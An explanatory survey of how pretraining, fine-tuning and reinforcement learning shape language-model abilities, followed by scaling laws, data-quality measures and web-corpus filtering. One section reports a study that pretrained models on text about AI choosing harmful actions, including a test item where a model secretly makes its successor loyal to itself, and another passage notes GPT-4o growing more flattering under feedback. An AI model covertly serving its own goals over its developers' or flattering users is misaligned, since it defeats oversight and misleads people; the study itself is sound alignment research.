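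Nobody can calculate the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound on its length. The researchers tried programs containing a prompt, programs containing training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them, and programs containing a small set of additional weights. They compressed the prompts and examples using the model's own predictions. Each token adds its pretraining loss, in bits, to the program's length, so text the model already predicts well adds little. Standard Python libraries don't count toward the length.

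The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, and the tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and following instructions that software can check (IFEval). Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved 2.6 to 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 545 characters of plain text, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it only to 78.4 per cent. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

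These figures support the hypothesis well. A few hundred bytes can't contain much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The figures also explain some of the earlier disagreement, because supporters were pointing to how little it takes for a model to reach a good score, and critics to how much more it takes to reach the best one.

The researchers then compared random, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. On mathematics, the best score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1 per cent with random weights and 67.6 per cent after pretraining. To reach its best scores, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed programs of about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for instructions, while SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes for mathematics. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the scores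 further. In their conclusion, the researchers give this length as less than a kilobyte.

The 6-gigabyte figure is probably far too high. It is about the size of SmolLM3 at 16 bits per parameter, so the program seems to have contained a complete set of new weights. The largest training set in the study is only about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored it and repeated the fine-tuning should do about as well.

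Post-training may do more than bring out what was already there. Program length doesn't include what post-training has already written into the weights, and the post-training data for both models included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, higher than any of their programs had reached with the pretrained version. The initial jump from a few hundred bytes is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison before and after post-training.

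### A thousand examples of reasoning

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a repeat of LIMA's experiment with long written-out reasoning. The model, s1, was trained on 1,000 difficult and varied questions, each with a solution written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by s1, its starting model, and models trained on larger sets. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

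| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples from which the 1,000 came brought no substantial gain. About half of the answers in the small set were wrong, and Yang infers that the model was learning patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers. He concludes that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights, and that pretraining limits what all later training can achieve.

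The results don't quite support this. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. The solutions also came from a stronger model and may have contained methods the starting model lacked. The 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 led to much better results than the thousand did on the competition problems, but hardly better ones on MATH500. The two sets had different teachers, so quantity may not be the reason, but fine-tuning on a thousand examples clearly left room for improvement.

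LIMO, also from 2025, makes the same case as s1 for small, carefully chosen reasoning sets. OpenThoughts, by contrast, is an open effort to build large ones. Developers who want the best possible model still use many examples. The Olmo 3 recipe includes 2.15 million, about 99,000 of which are science examples from a set based on OpenThoughts.

The small sets suggest that a developer's first thousand examples should be varied, difficult and well written, and that adding more of the same kind may be a waste. They don't show that a thousand examples are enough for hard problems, or that correctness is unimportant in general. A wrong final answer can follow many useful steps, but a wrong dose in a medical answer is simply harmful.

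### Whether automatic checks create ability

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is a harder case for the hypothesis. The model has no written solutions to imitate and learns only from which of its own attempts pass. Models trained this way score much higher in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether they have learned to solve new problems or to solve more reliably the problems they could already solve sometimes.

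The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a test of two problems, for example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning might then raise the first figure to 90 per cent but lower the second to zero, because the model stops trying the unusual approach that sometimes worked on the second problem.

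| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model is almost three times as good. With ten, it is already behind.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained model did. In a run the researchers carried out themselves, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

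Given hundreds of attempts, a base model might reach the right number by guessing. The researchers read the solutions to the 25 hardest school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. They also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems.

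By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. The examples used to train s1 also came from a stronger model, so this result is another reason to doubt that s1's ability was all latent.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide new abilities. It tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

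The first of these results needs a control. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If researchers select problems the model failed 256 times and test the same model again, it will solve some of them without further training. The gain on whole benchmarks doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that training extended what the model could do.

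*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) explains how a model could gain new abilities by improving only old ones. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step multiply. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 98 per cent, the model completes the proof 36 per cent of the time. A tester would see the model start solving a problem that had seemed impossible for it, even though none of the steps is new.

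Other work changes the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, and reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. This fits the results with DeepSeek-R1, because the teacher supplies something that the checks do not. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that developers should separate three aims that one reward now combines: preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones reliable, and finding new ones. Most of the benefit of its method came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

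Studies of model internals don't settle the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the probabilities of the outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning rose from near zero early in training to clearly positive by the end, and describes them as behaviours that training seems to build from scratch. But a feature with a score near zero may already have existed and had little to do with reasoning yet, so the scores are weaker evidence that training created these features than that description suggests.

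Part of the dispute is about definitions. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so strictly speaking, no answer is new. They propose asking what a model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and search, which they call its accessible support. Training elicits an ability when it makes answers within this range more likely, and creates one when it extends the range. Imitation can do either, depending on where the examples come from. Reinforcement learning can also do either, although a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model mostly limits it to elicitation.

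By this definition, training created the ability to produce the 50-step proof if we allow 256 attempts, but only elicited it if we allow a million. That seems right for practical purposes, but it means that a claim that training created an ability is incomplete unless it states the number of attempts. With a few hundred attempts, ordinary RLVR mostly made these fairly small models more reliable, and it extended the range of problems they could solve when training concentrated on problems at the edge of their ability. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model at every number of attempts.

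### What a model reads about AI

Pretraining may also supply dispositions. The web contains a great deal of writing about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model that has read it might behave accordingly when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining*, first released in January 2026, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They differed mainly in what they read about AI:

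- The first model read ordinary web text.
- For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds. The list flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text.
- The third read the ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems choose harmful actions in high-stakes situations.
- The fourth read the ordinary text plus a similar amount in which they choose well.

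The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers wrote documents to match the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but none for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns cover the article questions after identical post-training, each with a different instruction at the start of the prompt.

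| Pretraining text | Before: articles | Before: textbooks | After: "AI assistant" | After: "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 41 | 34 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Harmful AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. The effect extended to questions without matching documents and persisted after post-training. The model trained on ordinary text barely improved with the plain "AI assistant" instruction, which is closest to the prompt used before post-training.

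The model that had read about harmful AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, but they have no firm explanation. Timing also mattered. When they added the harmful documents only in the last billion tokens before post-training, the rate of bad behaviour with the plain instruction was 74 per cent at that point and still 48 per cent after post-training. Adding examples of good behaviour at the same late stage gave a rate of 14 per cent after post-training, nearly as good as adding ten times as many throughout.

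The results show clearly that text alone can change which action a model picks, but they are weaker evidence of how a deployed assistant would act. Choosing between two letters is an easy test, and a rate of 45 per cent is close to chance, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had no firm disposition. The post-training also focused on toxic or dangerous requests and hardly covered deception or the pursuit of power. Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, two ordinary models of similar size that had never seen the special documents, chose the misaligned action 13 and 14 per cent of the time with the plain instruction. Those models differ in many other ways, but they show that developers can reach similar rates by other means. The well-behaved documents also lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per model.

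### Tracing behaviours to their source

A language model gets its factual knowledge, its languages and most of the steps in a mathematical solution mainly from pretraining text. A prompt of a few hundred bytes or a set of 30 dialogues is too small to contain them. Holding a conversation and laying out an answer also depend on pretraining, but a base model does neither reliably until someone shows it what people want.

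Feedback most clearly changes how often a model does something it can already do. It made GPT-4o more flattering within one update, and feedback from automatic checks can take a model from solving a problem occasionally to solving it most of the time. In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training also removed most of the differences between the models in personality traits such as narcissism, but the differences in their high-stakes choices remained.

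Refusing harmful requests falls in between. LIMA's training set included only 13 examples of a partial or full refusal, and the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts. But it responded safely to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. A model can learn from a few examples that it should sometimes refuse, but recognising a disguised request seems to take either much more feedback or better preparation in pretraining.

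How much pretraining supplies is least settled for the hardest reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions can clearly extend what a smaller model can do, but those solutions are neither the smaller model's own pretraining text nor feedback on its answers. The added ability may come from the stronger model's pretraining, its reinforcement learning or both, and the smaller model's scores can't show which.

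## Measuring the value of more text and better text

A thousand well-chosen examples can change how a finished model answers, but pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and developers can't compare data sets by trial at that size. Instead they train many small models, fit a formula to the losses, and use it to predict the loss of larger ones. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. The best known is

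L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on unseen text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict a writer's next word with certainty. A/Nᵃ is the additional loss from the model's limited size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/Dᵇ is the corresponding loss from limited training text, and b sets how fast it shrinks as the amount of text grows.

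### The Chinchilla fit and what doubling the text does

The law in this form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so doubling either N or D doubles the compute. They concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and about a quarter of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. Both models are long out of date, but the law is still the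 usual starting point.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the law.

| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as the 2022 team later confirmed. The 2022 paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The 2022 constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The re-fit implies about 20.

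With the re-fitted constants, a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of

L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530

Doubling the text multiplies the last term by 2 to the power −0.366, or 0.776, and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Training tokens | Text term | Loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 2.530 | – |
| 40 billion | 0.276 | 2.450 | 0.080 |
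| 80 billion | 0.214 | 2.389 | 0.062 |
| 160 billion | 0.166 | 2.341 | 0.048 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.174 | – |

A 0.080 drop in loss raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token from 8.0 to 8.6 per cent. Doubling the parameters instead would use the same extra compute and lower the loss by 0.077. The two drops are almost equal, as expected near the best split of compute between parameters and text.

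The 2022 constants give a very similar drop in loss for the first doubling, 0.086. The two fits differ much more in the loss they predict for unlimited text, which is 2.17 with the re-fit and 2.05 with the original. Both describe the range covered by the experiments fairly well and differ most outside it.

### How far the law can be trusted

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous, by up to 15.2 per cent for some models. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model affected the results more, because it changes small models' counts by the largest proportion and so alters how the ratio appears to vary with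 compute.

The constants also depend on the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted the law to the 2022 results for C4, a filtered web collection, and obtained 0.353 for both exponents. With those constants, doubling the text of the one-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by 0.075, close to the earlier figure of 0.080. The choice of text and fitting method can affect other estimates more. For Gopher's compute budget, the 2022 team's estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 billion parameters on one web collection to 73 billion on C4.

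Predicting far beyond the fitted runs is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the law to the lower-compute runs in the 2022 data and tested it on high-compute ones, with a fifty-fold gap in compute between the two groups. The predictions got worse as the gap widened, although the same law fits well when the large runs are included. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the fitted constants nearly always depended on which range of runs the researchers included.

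Another problem is that this law adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so going from 20 to 40 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.080 whether the model has ten million parameters or a trillion. A tiny model can surely learn less from the extra text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that additive laws do not fit when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, and proposes one in which the effect of more text depends on model size. The additive law is good enough for modest changes near 20 tokens per parameter.

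### Quality has several meanings

The law counts all tokens equally. Developers who want to correct for this need to decide what makes one token better than another, and "quality" covers properties that often don't occur together. The examples below are invented.

| Text | Strong on | Weak on |
|---|---|---|
| A carefully edited textbook of astrology | Cleanliness, educational style | Factual accuracy |
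| A mechanic's misspelt forum post that correctly diagnoses a fault | Factual accuracy | Cleanliness |
| A railway timetable | Cleanliness, factual accuracy | Educational style |
| A thousand rewordings of one excellent article about maples | Cleanliness, accuracy, educational style | Variety |
| Multiple-choice questions in the format of a benchmark, some with wrong answers | Likeness to the test | Factual accuracy |

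A filter that scores one document at a time can't measure variety, because variety is a property of the whole collection. A thousand rewordings of one good document would each get a high score. Similarity to the test also depends on the test itself, which is outside the collection. For example, one common cleaning rule discards pages containing curly brackets or the word "javascript". This removes stray code from badly copied web pages, but it also removes programming tutorials, so it could improve a model's predictions of novels and worsen its predictions of code.

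Older research on databases has the same difficulty. It divides quality into dimensions such as accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, uniqueness and validity. These suit a table of customer addresses, each of which is either current or not, better than they suit a web page. A page of fiction, for example, has no obvious score for accuracy.

Defining data quality by its effect on a stated measure avoids this difficulty. Let q be the number of raw tokens that one token of the chosen text replaces. D tokens of the chosen text then count as q × D raw tokens, and the law becomes

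L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(qD)ᵇ

If q is 2, the better text lowers the loss by as much as doubling the raw text would, which is 0.080 in the example. A q of 2 also roughly halves the best ratio for splitting compute, from 20 tokens per parameter to about 10, because less text has the same effect. This agrees with a 2024 result that Besiroglu and colleagues cite, in which developers found that the best ratio was lower with better data.

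In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea at ByteDance. They scored web documents with two quality classifiers, sorted them into six groups, and gave each group its own density of information per token. They fitted the densities to 27 training runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The resulting law predicted the losses of larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15 per cent. That accuracy is good for planning, but it is no evidence that the classifiers rank documents correctly, because the researchers required the density to fall from each group to the next lower-ranked one. They also measured loss on five sets of test questions rather than on ordinary text, so a high density means that a text helps with questions of that kind.

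### Lowering quality with noise

If nobody can agree on what good text is, researchers can at least make text worse by a known amount. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality parameter Q, which is above 0 and at most 1, and state the law as

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Here α and β are the exponents for model size and amount of text, and γ sets how much the loss depends on text quality, Q. In the experiments, Q is the share of samples that the researchers did not corrupt, so it is 1 for clean text and 0.75 when they corrupted a quarter of the samples.

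They trained small models on two tasks, with seven levels of quality, three amounts of text and three runs of each combination. For next-token prediction, they used C4 and a model whose published dimensions imply about 100 million parameters. They spoiled a sample by replacing half of its tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. At the lowest quality, Q = 0.5, about a quarter of all tokens were random. For English-to-German translation, they used a model with 133 million parameters and replaced half of the tokens in a spoiled sample with blank padding. The table gives the average loss on clean test text for next-token prediction.

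| Training tokens | Q = 1 | Q = 0.8 | Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.87 | 3.95 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.67 |

The best fit for next-token prediction had a β of 0.396 and a γ of 0.401. Since D^β Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, the effective amount of text is D × Q^(γ/β). For next-token prediction γ/β is 1.01, so spoiling half of the samples reduces the effective amount of text by about half. For translation γ/β is about 0.69, so text with half its samples spoiled keeps about 62 per cent of its value. Subramanyam and colleagues read a γ below 1 as a sign that the effective amount of text falls more slowly than its quality, so that models tolerate moderate corruption. Their formula supports this reading for translation but not for next-token prediction. Padding probably misleads a model less than random words do.

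At 10 billion tokens, the largest size, lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raised the loss by 0.087, more than the 0.050 that the fitted law predicts. A curve through the three clean results suggests that these 10 billion tokens were worth only about 3.4 billion clean ones, although 5 billion of them were in untouched samples. The noisy half seems to have done harm, whereas at one billion tokens it added roughly nothing. These are rough estimates from three points, but they suggest that the value of clean text relative to noisy text isn't fixed.

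The experiments also used only one model size per task. The fit therefore includes the model-size term in the constant E, and the results can't show whether poor text affects large and small models in the same way.

Random noise is a poor stand-in for the flaws in most web pages, because a model cannot learn even ordinary English from it. A dull page, such as a hotel's description of its car park, is still grammatical, so a model can learn ordinary English from it, if little else.

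False pages also differ from random swaps because falsehoods repeat. Random swaps are independent of each other, so they partly cancel out over many documents. But if thousands of fluent pages state the same misconception, the model learns it as it would learn a fact, and the loss may even improve if the test text contains the misconception too. To support their method, Subramanyam and colleagues show that a reference model's representations of spoiled and original samples become less similar as the noise increases. This confirms that the noise damages the meaning, but not that real web pages are damaged in a similar way. They also assume that unaltered C4 has a quality of 1, although it is web text and contains plenty of dull and false pages.

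### Rankings that change with scale

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues studied more realistic differences in text quality. They made 23 versions of one web corpus of about three trillion English tokens. They made 14 by filtering and nine by having a language model rewrite pages, in most cases mixing these with original text. They trained over 2,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 100 million to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate scaling law to each version. They did not train any model on the same data twice.

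Their main finding is that the ranking of the datasets changes with scale. The dataset with the lowest loss in small runs could fall behind another in larger ones. The best choice also depended on whether model size, text or compute was the limiting resource. They conclude that developers should test data at or near the scale they intend to use.

A single q for each dataset could not produce such changes, because text worth twice as much per token at every size would always be better. The exponents must differ too. Suppose a narrow, well-written selection starts with a lower text term than raw text for the one-billion-parameter model, but has an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.366 because it contains less variety. The numbers for the selection are invented, while those for raw text follow the re-fitted law.

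| Training tokens | Text term, raw | Text term, selected | q of the selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 0.300 | 1.6 |
| 40 billion | 0.276 | 0.252 | 1.3 |
| 80 billion | 0.214 | 0.212 | 1.0 |
| 160 billion | 0.166 | 0.178 | 0.8 |

A developer who tested both at 20 billion tokens would choose the selected text, and at 160 billion would regret it.

If the bitter lesson applies to hand-picked data, q should fall towards 1 as compute grows, as it does here. Ardalani and colleagues found crossings that show this can happen, but most are between one way of choosing text and another. In the noise experiment, the advantage of clean text instead grew with the amount of data. So far the evidence supports neither Sutton nor Rogers in general.

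The size of the effects in the study is much less certain than their existence. Ardalani and colleagues report that at the compute of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of up to 182 between filters. Their experiments on filtered datasets used models of at most 8 billion parameters and at most 40 billion training tokens, so the figure comes from extrapolating the curves to at least 20,000 times as much compute. If the datasets differed only in q, a factor of 182 would require one token from one dataset to be worth about 160 from another.

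The fits were often unstable. When Ardalani and colleagues tested the models on text from other sources, such as medical abstracts or legal opinions, 59 per cent of the combinations of training and test text produced an E below 0.1. That would mean an ideal model could predict the test text almost perfectly, which is absurd. B and b also rise and fall together across the filters, with a rank correlation of 0.96, which may be partly an artefact of fitting. At 20 billion tokens, raising b by 0.02 and multiplying B by 1.6 leaves the text term unchanged, so it is hard to estimate B and b separately from a limited range of runs. Ardalani and colleagues refitted the data with a method that keeps E away from zero and report the same broad trends, which makes it more likely that the differences between datasets are real.

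The choice of test text also affects how datasets rank. Rankings of the 14 filtered datasets by their fitted constants agreed only moderately across test sets, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46. For the rewritten datasets, the average correlations were 0.54 to 0.91. A claim that one filter beats another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test and the scale.

### When a filter pays

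A simplified calculation illustrates how quantity and quality trade off. Suppose a developer has P raw tokens. A filter keeps a fraction f of them, and each kept token is worth q raw tokens. The model size is fixed, and the model trains on each token at most once.

If the developer can afford to train on T tokens and the filtered text is large enough to supply them all, the choice is between T raw tokens and T better ones, which are worth qT. The filter pays whenever

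q > 1

If the developer could afford to train on the whole pool, the choice is between P raw tokens and fP better ones, which are worth qfP. The filter pays only when

q × f > 1

When the training budget is larger than the filtered text but smaller than the pool, filtering is worthwhile if q × f is greater than T/P.

Take a pool of 200 billion tokens, a filter that keeps a tenth, and a q of 3. The 20 billion kept tokens are worth 60 billion raw ones. The re-fitted law gives these losses for the model with one billion parameters:

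| Token budget | Raw text | Filtered text | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.412 | Filtered |
| 60 billion | 2.412 | 2.412 | Equal |
| 200 billion | 2.328 | 2.412 | Raw |

The filter is a clear improvement at one developer's budget but a mistake at ten times that budget. It would need a q above 10 to be worth using at the largest budget.

That is a very demanding condition. If the values of tokens simply add up, the average raw token is worth 1 by definition, so the discarded tokens are worth

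r = (1 − qf) / (1 − f)

each. When q × f is above 1, r is negative. A filter can therefore beat training on the whole pool only if the text it throws away does harm. In the example r is 0.78, so the discarded text is worse than average but well worth reading for anyone with compute to spare. The spoiled samples in the noise experiment did meet the condition at 10 billion tokens. There f was 0.5 and q about 2.9, which gives a q × f of about 1.5. Dull web pages probably do not meet it.

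Good text runs out sooner for larger models. After removing near-copies, Liu and colleagues had 3.7 trillion tokens of English web text, and the best-scoring 5 per cent contained 185 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 9 billion parameters. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, would have needed more than seven times as much.

The rule leaves out several things. The value of a token depends on what else is in the dataset, so a second article about maples is worth less than the first. The value of q can change with scale, so a developer should measure it near the intended size. A smaller dataset also saves compute. Training on the 20 billion filtered tokens takes a tenth of the compute needed for the whole pool, so the developer could use the same compute to train a model with ten times as many parameters on the filtered tokens, for a predicted loss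 of 2.22. The best use of that compute on raw text, about 3 billion parameters and 63 billion tokens, would reach 2.29. The larger model would take more compute to run afterwards. The rule also leaves out repetition. A developer who runs out of good text can train on it again before turning to worse text.

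## Experiments that filter or rewrite the training text

Whether a filter helps depends on how much better the kept text is. Developers test this by training otherwise identical models on different versions of a corpus. Most versions start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. A team at the company Hugging Face turned 96 of these snapshots into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). They tested each step on models with 1.71 billion parameters.

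### From a web crawl to a corpus

The first step is to extract the text from the web page. A recipe page, for example, also contains menus, advertisements and a cookie notice. The plain text that Common Crawl supplies keeps much of this clutter, and Penedo and colleagues trained better models by extracting the text again from the original files. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found the same in *DataComp-LM*, where better extraction raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

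The next filters are a blocklist of adult sites, a small classifier that estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and rules that discard pages with too few words or too much repetition. After these filters, FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. The method, MinHash, splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words. A hash function turns every sequence into a number, and the program records the smallest. Two documents get the same smallest number with probability s, the share of their distinct sequences that they have in common. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group:

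P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Documents that share half of their sequences count as duplicates 5 per cent of the time, those that share three quarters do so 77 per cent of the time, and those that share nine tenths do so over 99.9 per cent of the time.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When the team removed them across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did little better than models trained without deduplication. In one snapshot from 2013, this removed about 90 per cent of the text. A model trained on the removed part, after deduplication within that part, did better than one trained on what was left, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Useful pages presumably stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so deduplication removes them from old snapshots and leaves the junk. Deduplicating each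 snapshot separately worked better, although a page that stayed online for years can then appear in the corpus dozens of times.

The team then tested the rules behind C4, the older web corpus. Deleting every line that didn't end in punctuation gave the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but removed about 30 per cent of the tokens. The other C4 rules together did better and removed only about 7 per cent.

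| After this step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extraction, language filter and basic rules | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Classifier for educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

### Whose idea of good text the classifier copies

Rules catch broken pages but not dull ones, so developers add a quality classifier. There are two common ways to train it.

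The FineWeb-Edu team used a language model with 70 billion parameters to rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, following written criteria. Rating the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so the team trained a model with 110 million parameters to predict the ratings.

The other way needs no ratings. Developers collect examples of text they like, add a similar number of ordinary web pages, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the first group. For the *DataComp-LM* corpus, usually called DCLM, the examples were answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, along with model-generated instructions and answers. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists a wider mixture, including teaching materials, highly rated web pages and textbook-style text written by models. Its developers chose fastText,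 a simple classifier that takes little compute, because they had so much text to score.

Either way, a few people write the criteria or pick the examples, and the classifier applies their choices to billions of pages. Much of the judgment also comes from other language models. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for identifying good training text, so asking people directly would not obviously be better.

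The classifiers also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two other classifiers showed larger increases. With a threshold of 3, about 6 per cent of the documents passed only after rewriting (the abstract gives 7 per cent), a large share for a classifier that normally passes about 9 per cent of FineWeb's tokens.

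Some of the increase may reflect real improvement, because a rewrite that removes clutter and orders the facts can make a page more educational. A second test suggests that the original ratings were also too high. Three students rated each of 100 documents by the same criteria as the language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

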